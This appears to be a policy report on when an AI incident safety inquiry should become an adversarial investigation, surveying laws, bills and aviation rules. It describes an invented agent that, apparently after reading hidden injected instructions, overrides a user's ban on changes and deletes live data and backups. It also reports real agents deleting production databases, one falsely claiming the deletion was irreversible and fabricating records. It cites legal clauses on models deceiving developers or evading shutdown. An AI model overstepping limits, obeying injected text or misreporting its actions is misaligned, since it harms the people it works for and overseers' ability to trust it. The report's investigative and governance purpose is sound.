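# When an AI incident inquiry should turn from safety review to adversarial investigation

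## What safety inquiries and adversarial investigations each do

Investigators have two established ways of finding out what happened after an accident or an attack. A safety inquiry, such as one by an air crash board, looks for causes so that the harm does not happen again, and it assigns no blame or liability. An adversarial investigation, such as one by a police force, treats someone as a possible wrongdoer and gathers evidence for sanctions or prosecution. Safety inquiries sometimes find signs that somebody intended the harm, and this can happen with AI systems as well as aircraft. In this report, "the switch" means the decision to open an adversarial investigation into an event already under safety inquiry. "The trigger" means the finding or event that requires either the switch itself or a decision on whether to make it.

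A hypothetical case shows why the decision is hard. A small online retailer uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, to clean up a test database. Overnight, the agent deletes the live customer database and then the backups. The retailer and the agent's developer review the logs and find an error message from just before the deletion, which could mean that the agent mistook the live database for the test copy. They also find that the agent had read a web page with hidden text instructing AI systems to erase stored records, and that an engineer at the developer had given it an access key far broader than the job needed. An hour before the deletion, the agent had written in its working notes that the retailer's ban on changes was keeping it from finishing, and that backups would let someone undo the work.

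The logs could fit a bug, a manipulated prompt, a careless developer, a goal the model pursued against its instructions, or two of these at once. AI Investigations' *First Hours*, a June 2026 playbook for people responding to an agent's harmful act, lists almost the same explanations and adds a fifth, that the report is wrong and a human did it. Responders should keep several explanations open and write down what evidence would distinguish them. The playbook is a first version that its maintainer describes as not yet battle-tested, but this advice seems right for the first day of an inquiry. AI Investigations also points out that an investigator rarely knows at the start whether the agent acted on its own, was used as someone's tool, or was compromised in an attack.

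Similar incidents have happened. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of the software company PocketOS with a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that the deletion took about nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours. PocketOS later recovered the data. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database during an explicit freeze on changes, falsely claimed the deletion was irreversible, and fabricated records. AI Investigations found no published investigation of the Replit case.

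### The two kinds of inquiry

The investigation rules of the US National Transportation Safety Board (2022) are a good model of a safety inquiry. The board's proceedings have "no adverse parties" and are not meant to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. They end in a statement of one or more probable causes, usually with recommendations for preventing a similar accident. The board can still compel cooperation. Its investigators can subpoena witnesses and documents, put people under oath, enter the accident site, copy records and take wreckage away.

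The difference shows in the rules on witnesses. A witness may bring one representative to an interview, who may be a lawyer but may not add to the testimony or speak for the interests of the witness's employer. A company whose product played a part in the accident can join the investigation and lend its technical staff, but it cannot send anyone who holds a legal position or represents claimants or insurers. The board presumably wants the company's engineering knowledge without its litigation strategy.

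CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a similar approach for AI, with an independent agency to find the root causes of significant incidents. Independence matters because self-investigation has a poor record. According to an essay in Communications of the ACM, Britain created its air accident branch partly because nobody learned anything when airlines investigated themselves.

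In an adversarial investigation, investigators have a suspect or are looking for one. The suspect can usually refuse to answer questions and can bring a lawyer who argues back. Investigators can search and seize, but they must legally justify each step, and the required level of proof rises as they go. To search a place in the United States they need "probable cause", which is unrelated to the probable cause of a crash. CAAF's *Obtaining and Examining Digital Evidence* (2023), training material from the US military's highest court, explains it as a fair probability that evidence of a crime will be found at the identified location. To convict, prosecutors need proof beyond reasonable doubt. A civil claimant generally needs only to show that the claim is more likely true than not. The investigation ends with a charge, a penalty or a judgment against a named party, or with a decision to drop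 the matter. If no individual did anything wrong, a prosecutor has no case, although a safety board could still publish a useful report on the same facts.

Macrae (2021), in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, applies the contrast to AI. "Tin kickers" are air crash investigators, who study the whole system around a failure and involve everyone with a stake in it. "Blade Runner" governance, named after the film about hunters of rogue androids, means singling out one deviant part, identifying the standard it breached, and punishing the breach, all in secret. Macrae wants much more tin kicking for AI and regards the Blade Runner approach as contrary to most of what safety researchers know. A single event can go through both kinds of inquiry. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the safety board published its report in 2019 and prosecutors charged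 the safety driver in 2020. Macrae cites the charge as an example of blaming one operator for the failure of a complex system.

### The candour problem

The logs record the overly broad access key that the engineer issued and when she issued it, but not why. Perhaps only she knows the reason. For example, a manager may have told her to skip the usual review, and she may have objected. An inquiry meant to prevent a repeat needs this information.

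The engineer has little to gain by talking if her employer can dismiss her over what she says or a prosecutor can quote it. The safety inquiry therefore promises to limit how her statement can be used later. A statement given under such a legal or written limit is a protected statement. If her statement reveals that the manager switched off a safeguard on purpose, knowing what might follow, an adversarial investigation has a suspect, and its best evidence is the protected statement. Giving investigators the statement would mean the engineer had been deceived, and engineers at other companies would then say nothing, but withholding it may let the manager escape. Forbidding quotation isn't enough, because investigators who have read her account know which emails to ask for and can build the case without citing her, which lawyers call derivative use.

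Safety-critical industries have mostly settled this conflict in favour of the promise of protection. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield and colleagues, 2020) describes in-house safety teams that keep their information out of line management and disciplinary processes so that staff will speak honestly. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, says the sole purpose of protecting safety information from inappropriate use is to keep it available. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, a pilot explains that he once reported his own mistake because the report went to NASA, which cannot enforce aviation rules, his identity stayed protected, and prompt filing gave him limited immunity for an inadvertent violation. This is one pilot's recollection, but whole industries have built their reporting systems on the same assumption that people will report if they are protected.

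A witness deciding whether to talk weighs roughly the chance that the inquiry switches to an adversarial investigation, times the chance that her statement then reaches the investigators, times what she would lose. Suppose, for illustration, that she thinks one inquiry in ten switches and that her statement would get through half the time. Talking then carries a one-in-twenty risk. Better protection, so that statements get through only one time in ten, would reduce the risk to one in a hundred. Making the switch five times rarer would have the same effect, so the designer of an inquiry can work on either. Vague rules discourage witnesses from talking, because a witness who cannot tell when an inquiry will switch, or what will happen to her statement, has to guess the risk, and her lawyer will advise her to assume it is high.

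### Why neither kind is enough alone

One response is to keep the inquiry blame-free whatever it finds. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) takes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson the lesson that blame is the enemy of safety, because it draws attention away from how the system as a whole produced the loss. This is persuasive for ordinary accidents, but much less so when somebody wanted the loss. A saboteur has no reason to be candid, whatever protection the inquiry promises, and has a strong incentive to use a protected interview to mislead investigators. Safety recommendations close the gap he used, but he can look for another. The recommendations may also be ignored. Macrae notes that Tesla failed even to acknowledge the safety board's recommendations after a fatal crash in 2016.

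Giving up punishment also means giving up deterrence. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes liability for harm done by AI agents as a stick, which deters careless companies and compensates victims, and immunity as a carrot, which in principle encourages companies to be open about their practices. The net is compensation without any finding of fault. A company that could count on immunity after a deliberate act would have little reason to fear liability. The no-blame tradition does leave room for accountability. Sidney Dekker's book on "just culture", on which *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* relies, is about balancing safety with accountability, and even the US safety board's priority over other federal investigations has an exception for suspected crimes.

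If companies expect an inquiry to assume the worst and involve prosecutors or litigators from the first day, they may hide what they find. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, reports that insurers and policyholders who want to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that companies then bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence. This evidence comes from cyber insurance, so applying it to AI is an inference, but a reasonable one because many of the same companies and insurers will be involved. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, find that organisations are already unsure what liability they take on by documenting and sharing incident data. An essay from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms and near harms, suggests that product liability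 for software may make it even harder for companies to collect incidents. Many companies already gather complaints and bug reports that serve part of the same purpose without using the word "harm".

An early suspect can also be the wrong one. If police in the invented case had begun with the engineer and her access key, they would soon have had a plausible culprit, and perhaps no reason to open the web page with the hidden instructions.

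A staged inquiry is meant to keep most of the benefits of both approaches. It starts under safety rules, while nobody knows which explanation is true and the people who understand the system are still willing to talk. It switches only if a trigger occurs, and then a separate team pursues the suspect. The possibility of a switch makes the protection promised at the start a little less reliable, and protecting statements may deprive the later investigation of some evidence. Whether a staged inquiry is worthwhile depends on how narrowly the designer defines the trigger and how well the protection holds.

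### Who could have meant the harm

Attribution means establishing which actor an act or purpose belongs to. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, sorts causes by entity, intentionality and timing, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, describe. An investigator needs a finer list of entities. In the invented case there are five candidates:

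- an employee of the developer, who may have acted alone and against the company's wishes
- the developer as a company, if its managers chose or approved the act
- a user, here someone at the retailer with a reason to want the records gone
- an outside attacker, such as whoever wrote the hidden text
- the model itself

The employee and the company need separate entries because a company has no mind of its own to examine. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The corporate criminal liability options paper* (2022), on English law, explains that a company can act only through people, so a court must always ask when one person's actions count as the company's. Some offences, including many environmental ones, require no guilty mind, and for these the company is usually liable once prosecutors prove the conduct.

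Only people and companies can face sanctions. According to the law firm Freshfields, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement completed in July 2026, starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable. It covers private law and non-deliberate harm, so it does not settle what happens in a criminal case. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper for England and Wales, raises the possibility of legal personality for AI. But according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the commission thought it unclear whether any present system was advanced enough to warrant it.

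A developer can examine, restrict or retrain a model, but should examine it first because retraining changes the evidence. Promising a model immunity gives investigators no grounds to trust its account, and its confession is weak evidence. AI Investigations treats an agent's statements about itself as artifacts rather than testimony, because agents produce fluent explanations that may be invented. If the deletion did come from a goal that the model pursued, the model could not be the defendant in an adversarial investigation. Investigators would have to ask about the humans, in particular whether anyone at the developer had seen such behaviour before and released the agent anyway.

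### Grades of fault

That last question is about how much a person knew and cared. Legal systems divide this into grades and draw the lines in different places, but the everyday meanings are clear enough. The engineer with the access key acted with intent if she issued it so that the agent would destroy the data. She was reckless if she had seen the agent delete files in testing, understood that it might do so again, and issued the key anyway. She was negligent if she never thought of the danger but a careful engineer in her position would have. If everyone took reasonable care and the agent still failed, the incident was a malfunction.

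Negligence has the most settled test of these. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, a law firm's guide to the taskforce's statement, lists the three things the test requires: a duty of care, a failure to meet the required standard, and foreseeable harm caused by that failure. A careless user of AI is likely to be liable on this test, so the retailer's staff could also be liable.

Intent is the clearest reason to switch from a safety review to an adversarial investigation, and malfunction is no reason to switch. Negligence probably shouldn't be enough by itself, because investigators can find some carelessness behind a great many accidents, and if inquiries switched each time, witnesses would soon be unwilling to talk. Recklessness is the difficult case because the person knew the harm could happen, as with intent, but didn't want it to, as with negligence.

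### The order of the work

Nobody has yet published a complete protocol for a staged AI inquiry. AI Investigations surveyed existing frameworks and found that they cover reporting, detection and causal analysis increasingly well, but it found nothing on how to investigate AI behaviour that looks intentional. AI bills and policy papers contain some parts of such a protocol. The rest has to be adapted from older fields.

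The work has a natural order, since each answer limits the next:

1. Find out what AI incident laws already require, because a private promise cannot override a legal duty to report.
2. See how aviation, tax, military and health bodies define the switch.
3. Work out what evidence can separate a developer's purpose from a user's or a model's, and how often attribution will fail.
4. Write the trigger. An intent trigger depends on what an actor meant to do. A conduct trigger depends on an observable act, such as altering logs, whoever did it and why, so it can still work when attribution has failed.
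5. Decide what protects the statements that people gave before the switch, and where legal privilege fits in.
6. Build the firewall, meaning the rules and separate staff that keep protected material away from the adversarial investigation. A filter team, made up of people outside both inquiries, can sort the material first.
7. Plan the handover, and the period in which both inquiries run at once.
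8. Try the whole design on a real incident.

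## What AI incident laws and bills allow in 2026

In 2026, there is a fair amount of law on reporting AI incidents but very little on investigating them. California and the EU already require some developers to report incidents, and New York will from January 2027. Members of the US Congress have proposed further reporting duties and two investigation boards.

None of the enacted laws has a rule for when a safety inquiry should become an adversarial investigation, and none names a finding that would trigger the change or an official who would decide. The federal reporting bills have no such rule either, and the published descriptions of the board bills don't mention one. The closest provision is in a 2023 draft for a cyber board, which specifies what prosecutors could take from the board's files but not when they should start taking it.

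The person opening the inquiry still needs to know who investigates under each law, what starts the process, whether statements are protected, and when material may go to enforcers.

### Duties already enacted

California's SB 53 was the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Among other duties, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, according to the legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The usual deadline is 15 days after discovery.

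*California SB 53* (2025) gives no public body the job of investigating incidents, so in practice the developer has to find the cause itself. In the law's findings, the legislature wrote that it wanted more transparency and that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. The law also strengthens protection for employees who report safety violations. That could help the engineer in the invented case if her employer dismissed her for going to the authorities, but it would not stop a prosecutor from quoting what she told a safety inquiry.

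New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed agreed amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and enforce parts of it, and the attorney general can also enforce it. Victims cannot sue under the act. An incident report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The report does not have to state a cause or name a suspect.

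The New York office that receives the reports also enforces the act. It can act on a breach without waiting for a safety inquiry to finish or find fault. A developer that wants a blame-free inquiry has to run one separately and decide what to use from it in the official report.

In Europe, Article 73 of the AI Act covers providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. As adopted in 2024, it gives a provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident, and less time after a death. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This last rule is probably the most useful for an inquiry that might turn from safety review to adversarial investigation, because it preserves evidence for both and applies regardless of anyone's purpose. The duties for high-risk systems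 start on staggered dates, so an inquiry should check whether they apply yet to the system involved. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the European Commission's AI Office under separate rules.

When OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation. Both points come from *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

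Reporting deadlines that start at discovery also do little about late discovery. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency, and OpenAI learned of it in August. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister said the company told his government only on September 10, by email to a general inbox.

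### The federal proposals

Two of the US bills deal mainly with what developers must disclose. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require incident reports to the Secretary of Commerce. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, combines incident reports with audits and independent checks on developers.

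Two more bills would create investigation boards. Senator Ed Markey proposed the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September. On November 18, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, according to Infosecurity Magazine. For comparison, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, drafted *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* in 2023 to give an existing board a firmer legal basis.

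| Proposal | Who investigates | What starts the process | Protection for statements | Route to enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | No outside body; Commerce can investigate breaches of the reporting duty | A listed event, which the developer must report within 7 days | Nobody may use the report against the developer that filed it | Commerce may share reports with law enforcement, under the same limits |
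| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers only | A critical safety incident, which the developer must report within 72 hours | Confidential filing, but no limit on use in enforcement | State attorneys general may opt in to receive reports; verifiers may refer violations |
| Markey's bill | Independent board with subpoena power | A major incident or a near miss | Anonymised near-miss reports | Board works apart from enforcement |
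| ROOT CAUSE Act | Board inside CISA | A majority vote of the board | Rules for sensitive material | Board has no enforcement power |
| 2023 draft | Board inside Homeland Security | The president, the secretary, or a two-thirds vote of the board | Voluntary statements only | Prosecutors may use the information if the submission itself stays undisclosed |

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, and would require incident reports, according to POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that the bill would also make developers preserve forensic records. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would have NIST, the federal standards agency, run a voluntary programme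 for reporting flaws in AI systems.

Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce it, but the text may well change. Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that in December, House Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI firms and seek new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing law.

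### A legal trigger that describes deception

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its own developer. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same clause, covering a frontier model "using deceptive techniques against its frontier developer to subvert" the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour must occur outside a test designed to produce it, and it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

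Lawyers normally use words like "deceptive" and "to subvert" about people with purposes. The clause could be read as an intent trigger, which would require someone to show that the model aimed to get around the monitoring, or as a conduct trigger, which would require only that the model produced false or misleading output that defeated the monitoring.

The second reading seems much more workable. A developer cannot establish a model's purpose within 72 hours, and one that would rather not report could use the first reading to delay almost indefinitely. The FRONTIER Act starts the clock once the developer has facts supporting a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This lowers the standard of proof but leaves open whether the belief must be about the model's purpose or only about what it did.

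The bill's definition of catastrophic risk has the same problem. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. One way a risk can qualify is if a model, acting without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. But those crimes depend partly on the human's state of mind, which is the main difference between murder and a fatal accident. To apply the test literally, investigators would have to imagine that a human did what the model did, then decide what that human would have intended.

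The deception clause is also narrow. In the invented case, the agent ignored a ban imposed by the retailer, which is a user. Replit's agent falsely told a customer that a deletion it had made could not be undone. Neither act is obviously deception of a model's developer, and neither came anywhere near the threshold for catastrophic risk.

Moran's bill is broader. It covers "behavior expressing that the model is attempting" to escape human supervision, mislead the people who test or run it, get past its safeguards, avoid being shut down, or reach systems it has no permission to use. The invented agent's behaviour might well qualify, if the Secretary of Commerce had designated its developer as one the bill covers. Its working notes about the ban would be the main evidence. The word "attempting" makes purpose relevant again, but the developer has to judge what the behaviour expresses, and it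 can do that from logs without a theory of what the model wanted.

The bill also covers near misses in which only luck prevented harm. One of its examples of luck is that the user did not intend harm, so a developer would have to report some dangerous events that were harmless only because of the user's intent.

None of these clauses requires attribution. They cover a model that an outside attacker manipulated into concealing what it did about as well as a model pursuing its own goal. This is useful in the first days of an inquiry, when nobody knows which happened. However, the clauses require only a report, not an investigation, and they do not address whether anyone at the developer knew about the behaviour.

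### What enforcers could do with a developer's report

The two reporting bills make almost opposite choices about use.

Under Moran's bill, no one could use a developer's report as evidence in a civil, criminal or administrative case against that developer, or obtain it for such a case through discovery (the process by which parties to a lawsuit demand each other's documents). Governments also could not use the information to bring an enforcement action against the developer, which seems to rule out much derivative use as well as quotation. The Secretary of Commerce could share a report with law enforcement agencies, but the same limits would apply to them. Filing a report would not waive legal privilege.

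Agencies could still use the information to respond to a danger to public safety or national security, and Commerce could use it to enforce the reporting duty. Anyone could also use information obtained independently of the report to establish liability. But the bill has no exception for deliberate harm. If a report showed that managers had caused the harm deliberately, prosecutors would have to prove the case against the company with other evidence.

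The protection applies to cases against the developer that submitted the report. It apparently would not stop a prosecutor from using the report against the engineer who issued the access key, or against the user, and this gap matters more for a safety inquiry. A company writing its report under these rules would have some incentive to describe the incident as one employee's mistake, the pattern Macrae criticised in the Uber case. It would be better to extend the protection to individuals who supply information in good faith.

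Interview notes are a second weak point. The ban on use in evidence or discovery covers only the report itself and material created for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting it. A safety inquiry interviews people mainly to find causes, so its notes would probably fall outside the ban even if the developer also used them for the report.

Moran's bill allows Commerce to issue subpoenas, question people under oath and refer matters to the attorney general. These powers are for enforcing the reporting duty. Penalties are up to $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Commerce could refer a company for failing to report an incident, but the bill has no referral procedure for a company that caused one on purpose.

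The FRONTIER Act gives enforcers much more access to incident information. The 72-hour report goes to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who must restrict access to staff who need the information. State attorneys general may opt in to receive the same reports, and the bill does not limit their use of the reports in enforcement. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours, so the police could easily learn of it before the developer's safety team has interviewed anyone.

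The bill also comes closer to an independent investigation. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, a private body that checks whether their safety measures are adequate. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment. The verifier would have access to staff and unredacted records, and could refer violations of the verification rules to the attorney general. The attorney general could also obtain the verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials on request, so enforcers could read notes of what an engineer told the verifier.

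The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development or use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would not need to make a finding about anyone's purpose. This is sensible because stopping a dangerous model is usually more urgent than working out who is to blame, and the two decisions can have different standards of proof.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, states could no longer adopt or enforce laws that impose new incident-reporting obligations on developers. How much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act this would displace may depend on what counts as "new". Investigators who began an inquiry under state rules might have to check whether those rules still apply.

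### Boards that would assign no fault

The two board bills follow the model of the air crash board. Markey's board would have five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. Its staff would include engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. Johnson quotes the bill's requirement that the board work "independently from regulatory review and enforcement actions without assigning legal fault or liability". Markey argues that companies have little incentive to disclose their own failures. Developers currently set the scope, terms and timing when outside groups such as the evaluation organisation METR examine their systems.

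The quoted requirement covers what the board may conclude, but not what it may share with enforcers. "Independently" could mean that the board proceeds regardless of what enforcers do, or that it keeps its evidence from them, and the difference would matter to a witness. According to ExecutiveGov, the board would also have to publish its findings and recommendations, which prosecutors could read. Even with strict rules on interview notes, a detailed enough account of the causes could show them where to look for evidence.

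Markey's bill also includes a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. If the board never learns who sent a report, it cannot pass the name to a prosecutor, so anonymity requires less trust in a legal promise than a limit on use does. But investigators cannot easily ask the sender further questions, which would be a serious handicap in a case that depended on what one engineer knew.

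The ROOT CAUSE Act would put its National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Members would decide by majority vote whether to open an investigation, using published criteria. The board would have no regulatory or enforcement power and would not assign civil or criminal liability. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board's subjects would include attacks linked to cyber terrorism. Terrorism is deliberate, so the sponsors evidently expect a no-fault board to examine intentional attacks. Criminal investigators would presumably work on the same attack at the same time. Under this design, evidence of intent would be a reason to start a second inquiry, and the board could continue its own.

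The United States has tried such a board before. The original Cyber Safety Review Board sat inside the Department of Homeland Security and was chaired by a department official, with a Google executive as vice chair. ProPublica reported that it had no subpoena power, full-time staff or dedicated funding. It never reviewed the SolarWinds attack, although the White House had directed it to, and the government later disbanded it. Australia has since set up a no-fault Cyber Incident Review Board on the American model, according to The Record's *Australia launches cyber review board modeled on version disbanded in US*.

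### What prosecutors could have taken under the 2023 draft

The 2023 draft would have given the American board subpoena power. The draft also has the most detailed rules of any of these texts on passing material to prosecutors.

The protections apply to information that a person or company volunteers or supplies at the board's request. They do not apply to information the board has to subpoena, although the board may still keep it from the public. This gives witnesses a reason to cooperate early. Only the board's federal members can vote on a subpoena, and two-thirds of those voting must agree. They must also consider whether the subpoena would affect a law enforcement effort, which is a rare requirement for safety reviewers to think about a parallel adversarial investigation before they act.

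Courts and regulators could not receive a volunteered submission in evidence or use it in proceedings. Governments could not use information obtained solely from such a submission to regulate the person or company that gave it, or to take enforcement action against their activities. But a large exception would let officials use the information to investigate or prosecute anyone "suspected or alleged" to have committed the cyber incident, conspired in it or helped with it, as long as the submission itself stays undisclosed.

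This permits derivative use. If the engineer volunteered that her manager told her to skip the review of the access key, prosecutors could use her statement to build a case against the manager, though they could not put it before a court. The exception does not exclude the person who gave the statement, so her own account could apparently start an investigation of her. There would also be little separation between the board and law enforcement, because the Department of Justice and the FBI would both have seats on the board.

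The drafters probably had the typical cyberattack in mind, in which the company talking to the board is the victim and the suspect is an outsider. Letting prosecutors use the company's information doesn't harm the company in that case, and it may welcome the help. In many AI incidents, the company with the information is also a possible wrongdoer, so the same exception would discourage it and its staff from talking at all.

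The draft also shows that a rule on how information may be used does not settle when a safety review should become an adversarial investigation. Prosecutors could start using the information as soon as someone was "suspected or alleged" to be responsible. An allegation is very easy to make, particularly after a public disaster, and the draft does not require anyone to weigh the evidence first. It would be safer to require a written finding from a named official before any volunteered material went to prosecutors. The draft's distinction between a document and the information in it is worth keeping, because the two need different rules.

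### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's brief is the most direct recent attempt to fix the reporting laws. It recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and independently investigating sufficiently serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan corrections and share the lessons, and someone would check that they made the changes. Regulators would also require more reliable attribution of agents' actions.

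The data requirement may be the most useful provision if an inquiry has to switch from safety review to adversarial investigation. If the law specifies which logs a developer must keep, investigators can preserve the evidence before anyone has to decide whether the incident looks deliberate. The requirement would also help define what triggers the switch, since a missing log would be a breach whatever the reason.

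GovAI also suggests piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reporting. A safe harbour is a promise to spare people or companies some penalty if they meet certain conditions. A saboteur could claim this protection by filing early unless the safe harbour has an exception for deliberate harm. If it does, somebody has to decide when the evidence is strong enough for the exception to apply, which is much the same as deciding when to turn from safety review to adversarial investigation. A pilot therefore needs to name the decision-maker and the standard of proof from the start. Otherwise a developer's lawyers will warn it that it could lose the protection when it most needs it.

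### What an inquiry can promise now

No AI law now in force makes what an engineer says in an ordinary interview a protected statement. A company opening a safety inquiry can promise not to discipline her for what she says, but that promise does not bind a prosecutor or a state attorney general. The company should tell her so before the interview.

The company should also list its reporting deadlines before the first interview, because some may pass while the inquiry is still collecting accounts. Where possible, it should write the official report from logs, access records and other material that doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation. In the invented case, the company can give the authorities the date of the access key and the text of the hidden instructions without using the engineer's account. It may not need to include her explanation of why she issued the key, since New York, for example,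 requires only a short plain statement of what happened.

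## How aviation, tax, military and health inquiries define the switch

AI incident laws lack a rule for when a safety review should become an adversarial investigation. Older fields have had to write rules for this kind of switch because air crash investigators sometimes find a bomb, tax auditors find a second set of books, and hospitals find that a patient was poisoned. For each field, an inquiry designer needs to know how the trigger is worded, what evidence it requires, who decides, and what then happens to the original inquiry.

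Aviation is probably the best model for AI, because its safety inquiries already work without blame and because it separates telling the police from putting them in charge. Tax rules describe the evidence for switching in more detail, but they come from audits, which were never blame-free.

### Aviation: suspicion is enough to tell the authorities

Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention is the international standard for air accident inquiries. If it becomes known or suspected during an inquiry that "an act of unlawful interference was involved", the investigator in charge must immediately take steps to inform the aviation security authorities of the states concerned. ICAO's training slides, *Informs acts of unlawful interference*, quote this rule.

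Unlawful interference means acts, or attempted acts, that jeopardise the safety of civil aviation. Examples include seizing an aircraft, destroying one in service, taking hostages, forcing a way into an airport, and passing on false information that endangers a flight. An investigator can recognise most of these triggers from conduct alone, and so will often have enough to act without establishing intent. Other triggers do depend on intent, such as using an aircraft to cause death, or bringing aboard a hazardous device "intended for criminal purposes".

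The standard of evidence is low. According to the slides, the investigator doesn't need to be certain, and the interference doesn't need to have caused the accident.

The slides also include a practice exercise that turns the rule into a procedure for a fictional country. The investigator in charge has one hour to assess the act and fill in a form. The chief investigator then has 30 minutes to decide whether interference is present or suspected. Drafting, approving and sending the letter to the security authority take up to 30 minutes each, so the letter reaches the authority within three hours. If the chief investigator decides not to notify anyone, that decision is recorded on the same form and kept in the file.

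ICAO labels the procedure purely educational, but two of its features seem worth copying. One is the written record of a decision not to call the authorities, which critics will most want to examine if the suspicion proves right. The other is finding out in advance whom to call at any hour. An AI developer has no aviation security authority to call, so it would have to identify the right police or cyber agency in each country where it operates.

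The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) uses nearly the same trigger, known or suspected unlawful interference, but leaves the definition of unlawful interference to national law. The investigator in charge must immediately inform the competent authorities and share relevant information with them, subject to limits on protected statements. The safety authority may still continue its own inquiry. Judicial authorities can also open an investigation, and the investigator in charge must then be notified.

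EU countries must also ensure that their safety and judicial authorities make arrangements with each other in advance. These must cover site access, evidence preservation, information exchange and conflict resolution, among other subjects, and are much easier to agree on before there is a suspect.

### The American rule: more evidence to change who leads

US law has separate thresholds for preserving evidence and for changing who is in charge. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, an inquiry by the National Transportation Safety Board normally has priority over any other federal investigation of the same accident. If a federal law enforcement agency suspects that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident and notifies the board, the board keeps its priority but must take the steps needed to preserve evidence of that act.

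The National Transportation Safety Board loses investigative priority to the FBI only if the Attorney General, in consultation with the board's chair, determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate that the accident may have been caused by an intentional criminal act" and notifies the board. The board may still continue its own investigation. Congress added both rules in 2000 and told the two agencies to revise their 1977 agreement to match.

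"Reasonably indicate" requires facts that another person could examine and find persuasive, whereas something can be "suspected" because of an investigator's experience and an odd smell in the wreckage. The American standard is still fairly low, because the circumstances need only indicate that a crime *may* have caused the accident, which takes far less evidence than a conviction.

The board's own regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, uses the phrase "suspected criminal actions" to describe the exceptions to the board's priority. That wording is looser than the statute's, and readers might think suspicion alone puts the FBI in charge.

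It makes sense to require more evidence for the FBI to take the lead than for an investigator to call the authorities, because a mistake does more harm. A groundless call wastes a few hours of officials' time, but if the FBI takes the lead in what turns out to be an accident, witnesses may stop talking and engineers may lose weeks of access. Preserving evidence is less disruptive than either step, and delay can make it impossible, so it should have the lowest threshold.

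In the hypothetical case of the deleted customer database, the hidden text on the web page would justify suspicion on the first day. It might also meet the American standard for changing who leads the investigation, if writing the text was a crime. The overly broad access key wouldn't meet that standard, because an engineer could have issued it in a hurry. If investigators thought she had been reckless, a prosecutor would still have to argue that recklessness counts as an "intentional criminal act", which is all the rule covers.

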